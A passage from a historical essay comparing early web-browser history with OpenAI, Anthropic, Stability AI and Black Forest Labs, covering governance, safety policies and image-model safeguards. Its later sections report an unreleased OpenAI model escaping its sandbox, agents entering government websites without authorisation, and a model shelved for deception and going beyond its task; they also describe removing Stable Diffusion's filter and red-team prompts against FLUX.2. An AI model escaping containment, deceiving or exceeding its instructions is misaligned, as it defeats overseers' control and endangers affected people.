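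Attempts at a compromise did little better. Dan Jaye proposed "certified cookies", which would carry a signed statement of how the sender meant to use the information. Browsers could then accept or refuse them according to the user's wishes, and auditors would check that senders kept their word. In May 1997 the W3C began a related project, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, to let sites publish privacy policies in a form that software could read. Microsoft used it in Internet Explorer 6 in 2001 to refuse some third-party cookies from companies without such a policy. But the browser couldn't tell whether a policy was true, so a company could get its cookies accepted by publishing a suitable policy, even if it was false.

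Kristol's group fixed the format and kept the privacy rule in a new version, RFC 2965, which the IETF published in October 2000. The big browser makers largely ignored it too. The group had assumed that companies would adopt the stricter European expectations for all their users, but "evidently we reasoned wrong," Kristol wrote. In 2011 the IETF replaced his standard with one that described how cookies actually worked and left the treatment of third parties to the browser makers, much as Merriman had asked in 1997.

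Kristol still thought the work had been worthwhile, because the publicity around RFC 2109 had made privacy a public issue. In June 2000 the Clinton administration banned cookies from federal websites unless there was a compelling need for them.

### Chrome keeps third-party cookies

Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox now block third-party cookies by default, which shows that a browser maker can change the default if it is willing to. Neither company relied on these cookies for its income. Google makes the most widely used browser, Chrome, and earns most of its money from advertising.

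In 2019 Google announced the Privacy Sandbox, a plan to replace third-party cookies in Chrome with other technologies, according to Clifford Chance's *The cookie doesn't crumble after all* (2025). One replacement, Topics, had the browser itself record the user's interests and pass them to advertisers. Digital rights campaigners had attacked an earlier version, FLoC, because they thought it would worsen discrimination and predatory advertising, Fortune (2024) reported.

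Google's competitors worried instead that losing third-party cookies would hurt them more than it hurt Google. Kristol had pointed out in 2001 that a ban on third-party cookies would not stop a site from profiling its own visitors. Google had so many visitors that it could do without such cookies far more easily than a small advertising network could. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, thought the plan could favour Google's own advertising business, and in February 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments from Google on how it would carry out the plan. Google postponed the removal to the second half of 2024, and then to early 2025.

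In July 2024 Google gave up on removing third-party cookies from Chrome and said it would offer users a choice instead. It dropped that plan too in April 2025. In *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome* (2025), Anthony Chavez, the Google vice president in charge, announced that Chrome would not show a new prompt and that users could still change the setting themselves. He explained that publishers, developers, regulators and the advertising industry disagreed about the change, and that technology and regulation had changed since 2019. Chrome would continue to block third-party cookies by default only in Incognito, its private browsing mode.

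The CMA released Google from its commitments in October 2025 because the plan they covered no longer existed. On 17 October, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) announced the retirement of ten of the replacement technologies, citing low adoption. These included Topics, as well as IP Protection, which Chavez had promised for Incognito six months earlier. Companies had little reason to adopt substitutes while cookies still worked.

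Google kept CHIPS, a feature that other browsers also support. Rijo's *Explaining CHIPS* (2026) describes it as a way to store a cookie under both the site that set it and the site in the address bar. In the earlier example, ads.example would have one number for the reader on the news site and a different one on the health site, so it could not connect the two visits by cookie. But the sender has to request this kind of storage. An advertiser that wants to follow people can send an ordinary cookie instead, and Chrome will accept it unless the user has changed the setting. This was still true in October 2026, when Inferse's *Chrome Introduces New Privacy Settings* (2026) advised readers to check the setting.

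Netscape closed in 2008, but its 1994 choice to accept third-party cookies is still the default in the most popular browser 32 years later, despite a formal standard against it. Being first can't fully explain this, since advertisers would have pressed any browser maker to allow such cookies. But hardly any advertisers were involved in early 1996, when the sub-group could still have chosen a different kind of cookie. The sub-group kept Netscape's because people were already using it.

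## OpenAI and the founders of Anthropic, 2015 to 2026

Mosaic's programmers left a public-interest lab and built the commercial version elsewhere. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, began as a charity and built the commercial version itself. A group of its researchers then left to found Anthropic, now one of its closest competitors. Both AI companies wrote down safety promises, which nobody at NCSA had done for Mosaic, so readers can compare what the companies promised with what they later did.

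### From charity to capped profit

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and several researchers announced OpenAI in December 2015. They argued that a nonprofit lab could focus on what was good for people because it did not have to earn a return, and encouraged its researchers to publish. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, which included developing AGI safely. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

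In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that would harm humanity and to do the research needed to make AGI safe. It also promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI expected to publish less of its research over time, for safety and security reasons.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write convincing paragraphs, but held back the full version in case people used it to mass-produce fake news or spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers thought OpenAI had been too cautious. Still, it had accepted that a lab might withhold its own work until it knew more about the risks, a safety norm that NCSA lacked.

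Donations could not pay for the computers that larger models needed. In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control to take investment and offer staff a share of the proceeds. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. The cap would therefore matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and much more later.

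The nonprofit's board kept final authority and tried to use it in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The nonprofit had the legal power, the code and the name, but it could not run the lab without the staff. NCSA had learned the same thing after its programmers resigned, while OpenAI's staff only had to threaten to leave.

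### The terms of the 2025 conversion

In 2024 OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and coordinated it with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, and OpenAI's charity was meant to benefit all of humanity.

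After pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. On 28 October 2025 Jennings announced that she would not object to the new plan. The Delaware Department of Justice lists the commitments she obtained in return:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company has the same mission as the nonprofit and uses the principles of the Charter to carry it out.
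- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays in the nonprofit. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but is not one of its directors.
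- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including that chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- The nonprofit gets access to the company's research, models and staff.
- The attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The California Attorney General (2025) signed a separate agreement with OpenAI under which both the nonprofit and the company would keep their headquarters in the state. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it restricts the nonprofit's governance rights.

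These terms go much further than the University of Illinois's settlement with Netscape, which gave the university no say over the browser. Because OpenAI needed their consent, Jennings and Bonta were able to obtain a committee that can block a product. Netscape had needed only an assurance that the university would not sue.

The terms also show how much power the charity had lost inside OpenAI, since it had to negotiate for access to research that its own lab had started. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing.

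Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, thought the nonprofit's control was "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit tried to do so when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but the attempt failed, which supports his case more than it weakens it. The rule about separate directors is also weak, because as few as two people need to be independent of the company's board. The power to stop a release is the most valuable of the new terms, if the committee is willing to use it when staff and investors want the product released.

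### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later started his own AI company. He sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity, then abandoned its mission and profited from doing so. The main legal claim was breach of charitable trust, which means failing to use charitable donations for their intended purpose.

Musk had given OpenAI $38 million, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). He asked for $150 billion, to be paid to a charitable trust rather than to him. He also asked the court to undo the for-profit conversion and remove Altman from the board, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Scripps News, OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this and had sued because he could not have sole control.

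The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue, and they found that he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case.

Because the jurors found that Musk had sued too late, they never decided what a charity is owed when its research turns commercial. Michigan Public (2026) noted that they had sidestepped the central claim, breach of trust. If the suit had been in time, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, they and the judge would have had to decide whether the founders misused Musk's donations and broke promises to him. Neither OpenAI's supporters nor its critics can fairly cite the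 case as settling whether the conversion was wrong.

For now, the best answer to the question is the list of conditions that the two attorneys general negotiated. The conditions are practical, since public officials can keep checking whether OpenAI meets them. But they set no rule for the next charity, whose attorney general may ask for less.

### The departure that became Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. Sources disagree about the number of founders, as they did about the number of Mosaic developers. According to Anthropic's share filing of October 2026, seven people hold the founders' votes. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the company still considers it fair to call Mann a co-founder.

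The founders gave safety as a reason for leaving, which none of the Netscape engineers did. Amodei has also said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own, which resembles the Mosaic programmers' complaint about losing control of their project. These accounts come from the people who left, but there is independent evidence that their concern about safety was real. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, and the paper he wrote that year with Chris Olah, another future founder, supports this. Both worked at Google at the time, so they had this safety norm before they joined OpenAI.

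Anthropic's founders also took valuable knowledge with them. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had helped show that language models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, and Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. OpenAI kept the code, the models and most of its staff, and Anthropic did not displace it as Netscape had displaced Mosaic. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but chose to use it for safety research before releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won most of the early users.

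Anthropic was at first more cautious than OpenAI, and this hurt it commercially. It is harder to say whether its founders reduced the overall risk, because they also gave OpenAI another strong competitor. Google and others would have competed with OpenAI anyway, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have since cited their competitors as a reason to keep their own promises flexible.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

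In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early example of a safety framework, which is a company's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. The policy set up AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels used for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If tests showed that a model could, for example, give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to strengthen its protections against theft and misuse before going further.

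The policy also covered what would happen if the safeguards were not ready. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The company had therefore promised to slow down even if nobody else did.

Anthropic keeps a public list of the versions and its reasons for each change:

| Version | Effective | Main change |
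|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Introduced safety levels and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three, and made the policy more flexible |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split the one for automated AI research in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Exempted more kinds of insider from the security standard |
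| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gave Anthropic's trust a role in outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons |

When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy, it admitted that it had not fully followed the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so they might have underestimated the model. Tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required, which was meant to catch a dangerous ability well before a larger model acquired it. Anthropic judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most. It deserves credit for publishing the list, but it responded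 to the late tests by giving itself more time.

Version 2.2 made a small change to a footnote that made Anthropic's third-level security standard easier to meet. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic was open about the change, but the timing was awkward because eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

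These changes left the central promise in place. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Nine months later, version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it, and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent. The new version requires the company to publish safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and Risk Reports that estimate the danger from all the models it has released.

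The other reason was competition. PC Gamer's headline summarized this argument as a pause being "basically pointless" when everyone else was blazing ahead. On this view, if one careful company stops and the rest do not, the world gets the same dangerous models from less careful companies. People at Anthropic who supported the change also pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. They accepted that Anthropic had let readers think the policy was more binding than it was.

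Critics replied that readers had not misunderstood anything. They argued that if the pause had depended on what competitors did, the policy could have said so from the start. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called the new version the most significant update to the policy so far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had given up firm limits and would now judge whether its own arguments were reasonable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he still credited the company with admitting the change openly instead of quietly breaking its promise later.

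The critics are right that this was a large loss. Under the old policy outsiders could, at least in principle, compare Anthropic's conduct with a rule, whereas now they have to judge the company's reasoning, with help from the Risk Reports. But the old commitment to pause at a threshold was already becoming less useful, because it was getting harder to tell whether a model had crossed one. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was increasingly difficult to rule out and that the decision depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

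On 30 November 2026 Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is narrower than the one in the original policy, which applied to training. It is also voluntary, so the company can end it at any time. Still, under its weaker policy Anthropic did something close to what the stronger one was meant to guarantee.

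### The trust and the founders' share

Anthropic's founders also tried to protect the safety norm through the company's ownership. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders, can elect a majority of the company's board and holds a single special share that pays nothing. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trust had four trustees and one empty seat in October 2026. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of a health charity; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Since April the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

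The founders have their own special share, held by a company that the seven of them own. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

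The founders' control does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares. By Lichtenberg's figures, 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so each founder owns roughly 1.4% and all seven together about 10%. If they keep their pledge to give away 80% of their equity, they will own about 2% between them and still hold 50.1% of the vote. Neither public shareholders nor Amazon and Google, whose shares mostly have no vote, can force them to put profit first.

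The arrangement protects the founders' judgement, whether or not it is good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders could overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees voted with them. He also thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and Bernanke and Shah are not known for work on AI risk. The trust has substantial formal powers, but as long as the founders stay and agree with one another, Anthropic's safety norm depends mainly on them. Mosaic's safety norm depended on Andreessen, Bina and McCool in much the same way, though with far less formal governance.

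Anthropic also has no equivalent of Jennings and Bonta, because it was never a charity and so no attorney general represents the public as its beneficiary. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. OpenAI broke more visibly with its original structure, but it now answers to public officials in a way that Anthropic does not.

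### Evidence for and against OpenAI

Some events in 2024 support the view that OpenAI became careless once its most cautious researchers had gone. In July 2023 it had promised 20% of its computing power to a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, followed him there in August. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October, and OpenAI disbanded his team as well.

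In April 2025 OpenAI also qualified its safety framework, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, objected to the clause. Anthropic had not yet dropped its commitment to pause, so its written promise was stronger than OpenAI's.

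The evidence from 2026 mostly points the other way. In August an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and OpenAI paused training on its most advanced systems. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources to safety. OpenAI later explained that, after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, it had stopped certain training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), it paused training again in late September, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation.

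On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, added that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on work without human help. The ability that made the model worth selling was closely related to the problem. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks but that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

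Eric Bina withdrew his faulty fix for Mosaic only after users had downloaded it, whereas OpenAI found the problem before any customer had the model and gave up a planned product because of it. This is strong evidence against the idea that a commercial lab will release whatever it has built. But the decision wasn't purely private. The Wall Street Journal had already reported the cancellation, and technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day to discuss how people could abuse their models. OpenAI also set the standard itself, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the delay was short.

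The decision is also weak evidence that the attorneys general's terms work. The company explained it through Jain, one of its managers, and there is no sign that the nonprofit's committee had to overrule anyone. The committee's power will matter most when it opposes a model release that the company wants.

### Money on another scale

Unlike NCSA, a publicly funded lab, OpenAI was a private charity whose sole purpose was to make a dangerous technology go well. Its change of direction therefore raised the question of whether it had broken its promises to its donors and the public, a question Netscape's founders never faced. Its stated purpose also gave the attorneys general something to enforce.

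The second difference is cost. Jim Clark started Netscape with $4 million to $5 million. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, roughly 30,000 times as much. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filing showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz put its total computing commitments at about $800 billion. OpenAI, valued at $852 billion at the time of the Musk trial, also has commitments to Microsoft and others.

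A company with bills of this size needs its revenue to keep growing, which makes every pause expensive. It also needs suppliers that are often its investors, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Voting control can keep these companies from dictating decisions at Anthropic, but the founders still have to pay for the computers. Mowshowitz read the October filing as a warning that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its research. Five weeks later, the company paused its releases despite this pressure.

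On the day of that announcement, both companies asked for rules that would bind their competitors too. Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, offered a starting point for shared safety standards. Each company had already weakened a written promise because a competitor might not make the same one. Competition had also helped push Netscape to take SSL to the IETF.

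## From a Munich university group to Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, 2021 to 2026

Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download from August 2022, came from a partly publicly funded university group, so its origins were closer to Mosaic's than OpenAI's were. Björn Ommer, a computer scientist, led the group first at Heidelberg University and then at Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) in Munich. The German Research Foundation and the federal economics ministry each paid for some of the work, the ministry through a project on safe AI for self-driving cars.

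### How latent diffusion works

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to pictures and having a neural network estimate the noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it a little at a time until a picture appears. In 2021 the best of these networks worked on every pixel at every step, so training one could take a graphics chip hundreds of days. Much of that computation went into fine detail that people can't see.

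Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the work into a smaller space:

1. A network called an encoder compresses the picture. A picture of 256 × 256 pixels, with three colour values each, is 196,608 numbers. The encoder in the group's text-to-image model turned it into a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers in each cell. That makes 4,096 numbers, 48 times fewer, and the grid is called a latent.
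2. During training, the developers add noise to the latent, and a second network guesses the noise. A third network turns the caption into numbers that the second can use, so that it learns which pictures go with which words.
3. To make a new picture, the second network starts from a grid of pure noise and cleans it over many steps, often between 50 and 250.
4. A decoder, trained together with the encoder, turns the clean grid back into pixels in one pass.

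In training, the developers try to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ_θ(y))‖²

Here ε is the added noise, z_t is the noisy latent at step t, y is the caption, and τ_θ is the network that encodes it. The second network's estimate of that noise is ε_θ, and L is the estimate's average squared error.

The group trained versions that shrank each side of the picture by factors from 1 to 32, all on the same kind of chip and for the same number of steps. Training was slow with little or no compression, and a factor of 32 lost too much of the picture. Factors between 4 and 16 worked well.

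The group used the milder factor of 4 for its best result on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The table compares that model with OpenAI's ADM-G, which worked directly on pixels. FID measures how much generated pictures differ from real ones, so lower is better.

| Model | Training, in days on one V100 chip | FID |
|---|---|---|
| ADM-G | 962 | 4.59 |
| ADM-G, drawing small pictures and enlarging them | 349 | 3.85 |
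| Latent diffusion | 271 | 3.60 |

By the group's conversion, 271 V100 days equal about four months on one newer A100 chip, which a university can afford. The group's text-to-image model scored almost as well as OpenAI's GLIDE (12.63 against 12.24, where lower is better) with about a quarter of the parameters. The method let a small group compete with far richer labs on published tests.

Training Stable Diffusion took about 50 times as much compute as training the ImageNet model. In CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the page that documents the model (CompVis is the Ommer group's name online), Rombach and Patrick Esser put the training at 150,000 A100 hours, or about 17 years on one chip.

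### Who made Stable Diffusion

Stability AI, a London start-up that former hedge fund manager Emad Mostaque had launched in 2019, provided the computing. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits Rombach, then a doctoral student in Ommer's group, and Esser with leading the project. Esser had co-written the latent diffusion paper and by then worked at Runway, a New York company that makes AI video tools. According to the announcement, the training ran on Stability's cluster of 4,000 A100s. The model card lists 256, presumably the part of the cluster that this job used. The pictures came through LAION, a German nonprofit that had compiled a list of 5.85 billion web images with captions.

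LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022) credits Ommer's group with the algorithm and describes Stability as the start-up that supported the group with servers. As the model became famous, the public came to associate it mainly with Stability. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) reports a Forbes investigation in which Ommer complained that a company with a big press department "can rebrand history in your interest". He said that, as far as he knew, Stability had not heard of the work when his group created it. Mostaque answered that Stability had repeatedly called itself a collaborator alongside LMU and Runway.

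Ommer is right about latent diffusion, which his group had published eight months before the launch. But Stability paid for the training that made Stable Diffusion worth using, and its launch announcement named the university researchers at the top. By May 2023, Stability AI (2023) was telling Congress only that it had "collaborated with research partners". The Mosaic programmers accused their own lab of taking the credit, whereas here the lab's professor accused the sponsor.

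Runway and Stability also quarrelled over control of the model. In October 2022 Runway uploaded version 1.5 to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and Stability asked the site to take it down, calling it a leak of Stability's intellectual property. A Hugging Face staff member, julien-c, posted the request publicly in *Report: Legal issue(s)* and invited both companies to explain themselves. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability for its "compute donation". Stability withdrew the request.

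Safety was part of this quarrel. Anna Eshoo, a member of Congress from California, had asked the White House that September to act on models like Stable Diffusion because people were using them to make violent and sexual images. Daniel Jeffries, Stability's chief information officer, wrote that the company was holding version 1.5 back to make illegal uses harder. Many users in the thread thanked Runway for releasing it uncensored. Stability could not make Runway wait, and the licence gave it little ground to try.

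### The filter and the licence

Rombach and colleagues wrote in 2021 that cheaper image generation would make deepfakes easier and that women suffered most from them. The first researchers to receive Stable Diffusion's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a model, could not pass them on without the authors' consent. Esser then replaced those terms with an open licence in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*. The public release came within weeks of the release to researchers, whereas OpenAI had spread the release of GPT-2 over nine months.

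CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) let people use, change, share and sell the model, on condition that they passed on a list of forbidden uses. The list barred using it to break the law, exploit or harm minors, spread false information to hurt others, or harass people. NCSA had done roughly the reverse with Mosaic, restricting who could sell the program but hardly restricting what users did with it. LMU had no exclusive rights left to sell, whereas Illinois had sold Mosaic's to Spyglass. CompVis could not monitor what people did with copies on their own computers, so the list worked mainly as a statement of what the group disapproved of.

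Stability also shipped a filter that compared each finished picture with a fixed list of sexual concepts, according to the copy of the model card hosted by DeepInfra, and blacked out close matches. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the company told users that they could readily adjust the filter's settings. Users could also delete the filter, because it ran on their own computers as a separate piece of code. Javier Rando and colleagues reverse-engineered it that autumn and found that it ignored violence.

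Netscape's cookie setting mattered because most people never changed it. Ordinary users will likewise leave on a filter that is on by default, which spares them pictures they did not ask for. The filter does very little for the victim of a deepfake, since the person making one will switch it off.

The university researchers had been more open than their sponsor about the risk. In their model card, they recommended the model for research only and warned that it was "not fit for product use" without further safeguards because its training data contained adult material, but their licence permitted commercial products.

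Stability made a stronger change in November 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that the company had removed sexual content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, a change users can't undo by deleting a line of code. It had also made pictures of celebrities harder to produce. Users who disliked these changes could keep using version 1.5. Runway later removed its page for that version, but other people still host copies, such as ZXC172's archive, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*.

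### Abuse images in LAION's links

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that he had found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse through LAION's list of training data, using tools that recognise known images. Outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them. The list held links rather than pictures, but anyone who had trained a model from it had probably downloaded some of the images. LAION withdrew the list at once. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, having removed 2,236 links with help from child protection groups.

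The entries were a tiny fraction of the billions on the list, and most of the danger may come instead from models trained on both ordinary images of children and adult pornography, which can combine the two. Still, it was possible in 2022 to check for known images, and the nonprofit, the university group and the company had all missed these. Cleaning the list did not change Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people had already copied all over the world.

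Thiel could make this finding because LAION's list was public and he could search it. Nobody outside a company can search its private collection, which is one argument for fully open models such as those of the nonprofit Ai2.

### From Stability AI to Black Forest Labs

Four of the five researchers who wrote the latent diffusion paper eventually joined Stability. Three of them, Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz, had left by 20 March 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Three of Stable Diffusion’s original developers reportedly leave Stability AI* (2024). Stability had been spending $8 million a month, well above its revenue, and had already lost several senior engineers and its general counsel. Mostaque resigned on 22 March after quarrels with investors, Fortune (2024) reported.

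That August Rombach and his colleagues launched Black Forest Labs in Freiburg, with an image model called FLUX.1. The company was spun out of Stability rather than the university, though its know-how had started in Ommer's group. Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) puts its first funding round at $31 million, led by Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that Marc Andreessen of Netscape started with Ben Horowitz. The firm also led the second round, which Black Forest Labs did not announce at the time, according to Chowdhry's *Black Forest Labs* (2025). In December 2025 the company raised $300 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion, and Fortune (2026) lists Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia among the participants. The total is over $450 million, which is large for a team of about 100 but far less than Anthropic's $141 billion.

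Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft build on Black Forest Labs' models. In July 2026 the company launched FLUX 3, which works across images, video and sound and can also predict actions, which is useful for robots. On 3 December it announced a model that makes a picture in three seconds and ranks above Google's Nano Banana 2.1 in third-party ratings (*Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026). The company is therefore still at or near the frontier of its field.

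Ommer stayed in Munich, where the machine learning centre MCML still lists him as one of its lead researchers. His group has kept publishing, for example on estimating depth from a single photograph with a method built on Stable Diffusion, but it does not seem to have released a rival to FLUX. MCML's *Björn Ommer on AI Art and Stable Diffusion* (2023) points to an article in which he explains the decision to make Stable Diffusion open. The Munich group could return to research because Stability, Runway and thousands of volunteers were already maintaining versions of its model, whereas NCSA had to look after Mosaic's users for years after its programmers left.

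### Black Forest Labs' safeguards

FLUX.1 first became widely known through Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, where users made many strange and sometimes offensive pictures. Seven months after FLUX.1's launch, Black Forest Labs joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images (*IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content*, 2025). Membership gave the company tools for removing known abuse images from training data, the check that had been missing with LAION.

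In its *Responsible AI Development Policy* (2025), Black Forest Labs promises to filter its data, test each model for unsafe behaviour before release, and attach licences that forbid unlawful use. It also promises to moderate unlawful content on its own servers "when law requires". The policy sets no threshold at which the company would withhold a model, so it is looser than the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic, though it also covers different dangers.

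Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) provides the best evidence about the results. The company hired Cinder, a trust and safety firm, to attack the five open FLUX.2 models with about 3,800 prompts before release. Some prompts were direct or disguised requests for abuse images, and others paired a photograph with an instruction to undress the person or make them look younger. Human reviewers classified the results. The FLUX.2 models failed less than a tenth as often as popular open models from other companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Extra training against these requests had cut failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models.

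This is an improvement on 2022, because the protection is now in the weights, so a user can't remove it by deleting a filter. But Black Forest Labs paid for the tests and published the results itself, and it showed each model's failure rate only relative to the worst one, so readers can't tell how often FLUX.2 fails. Cinder also did not test what happens when someone retrains the model on forbidden pictures, which is the most important test because retraining is the obvious route for a determined abuser. Black Forest Labs expects retraining to be harder than with other models, which is plausible.

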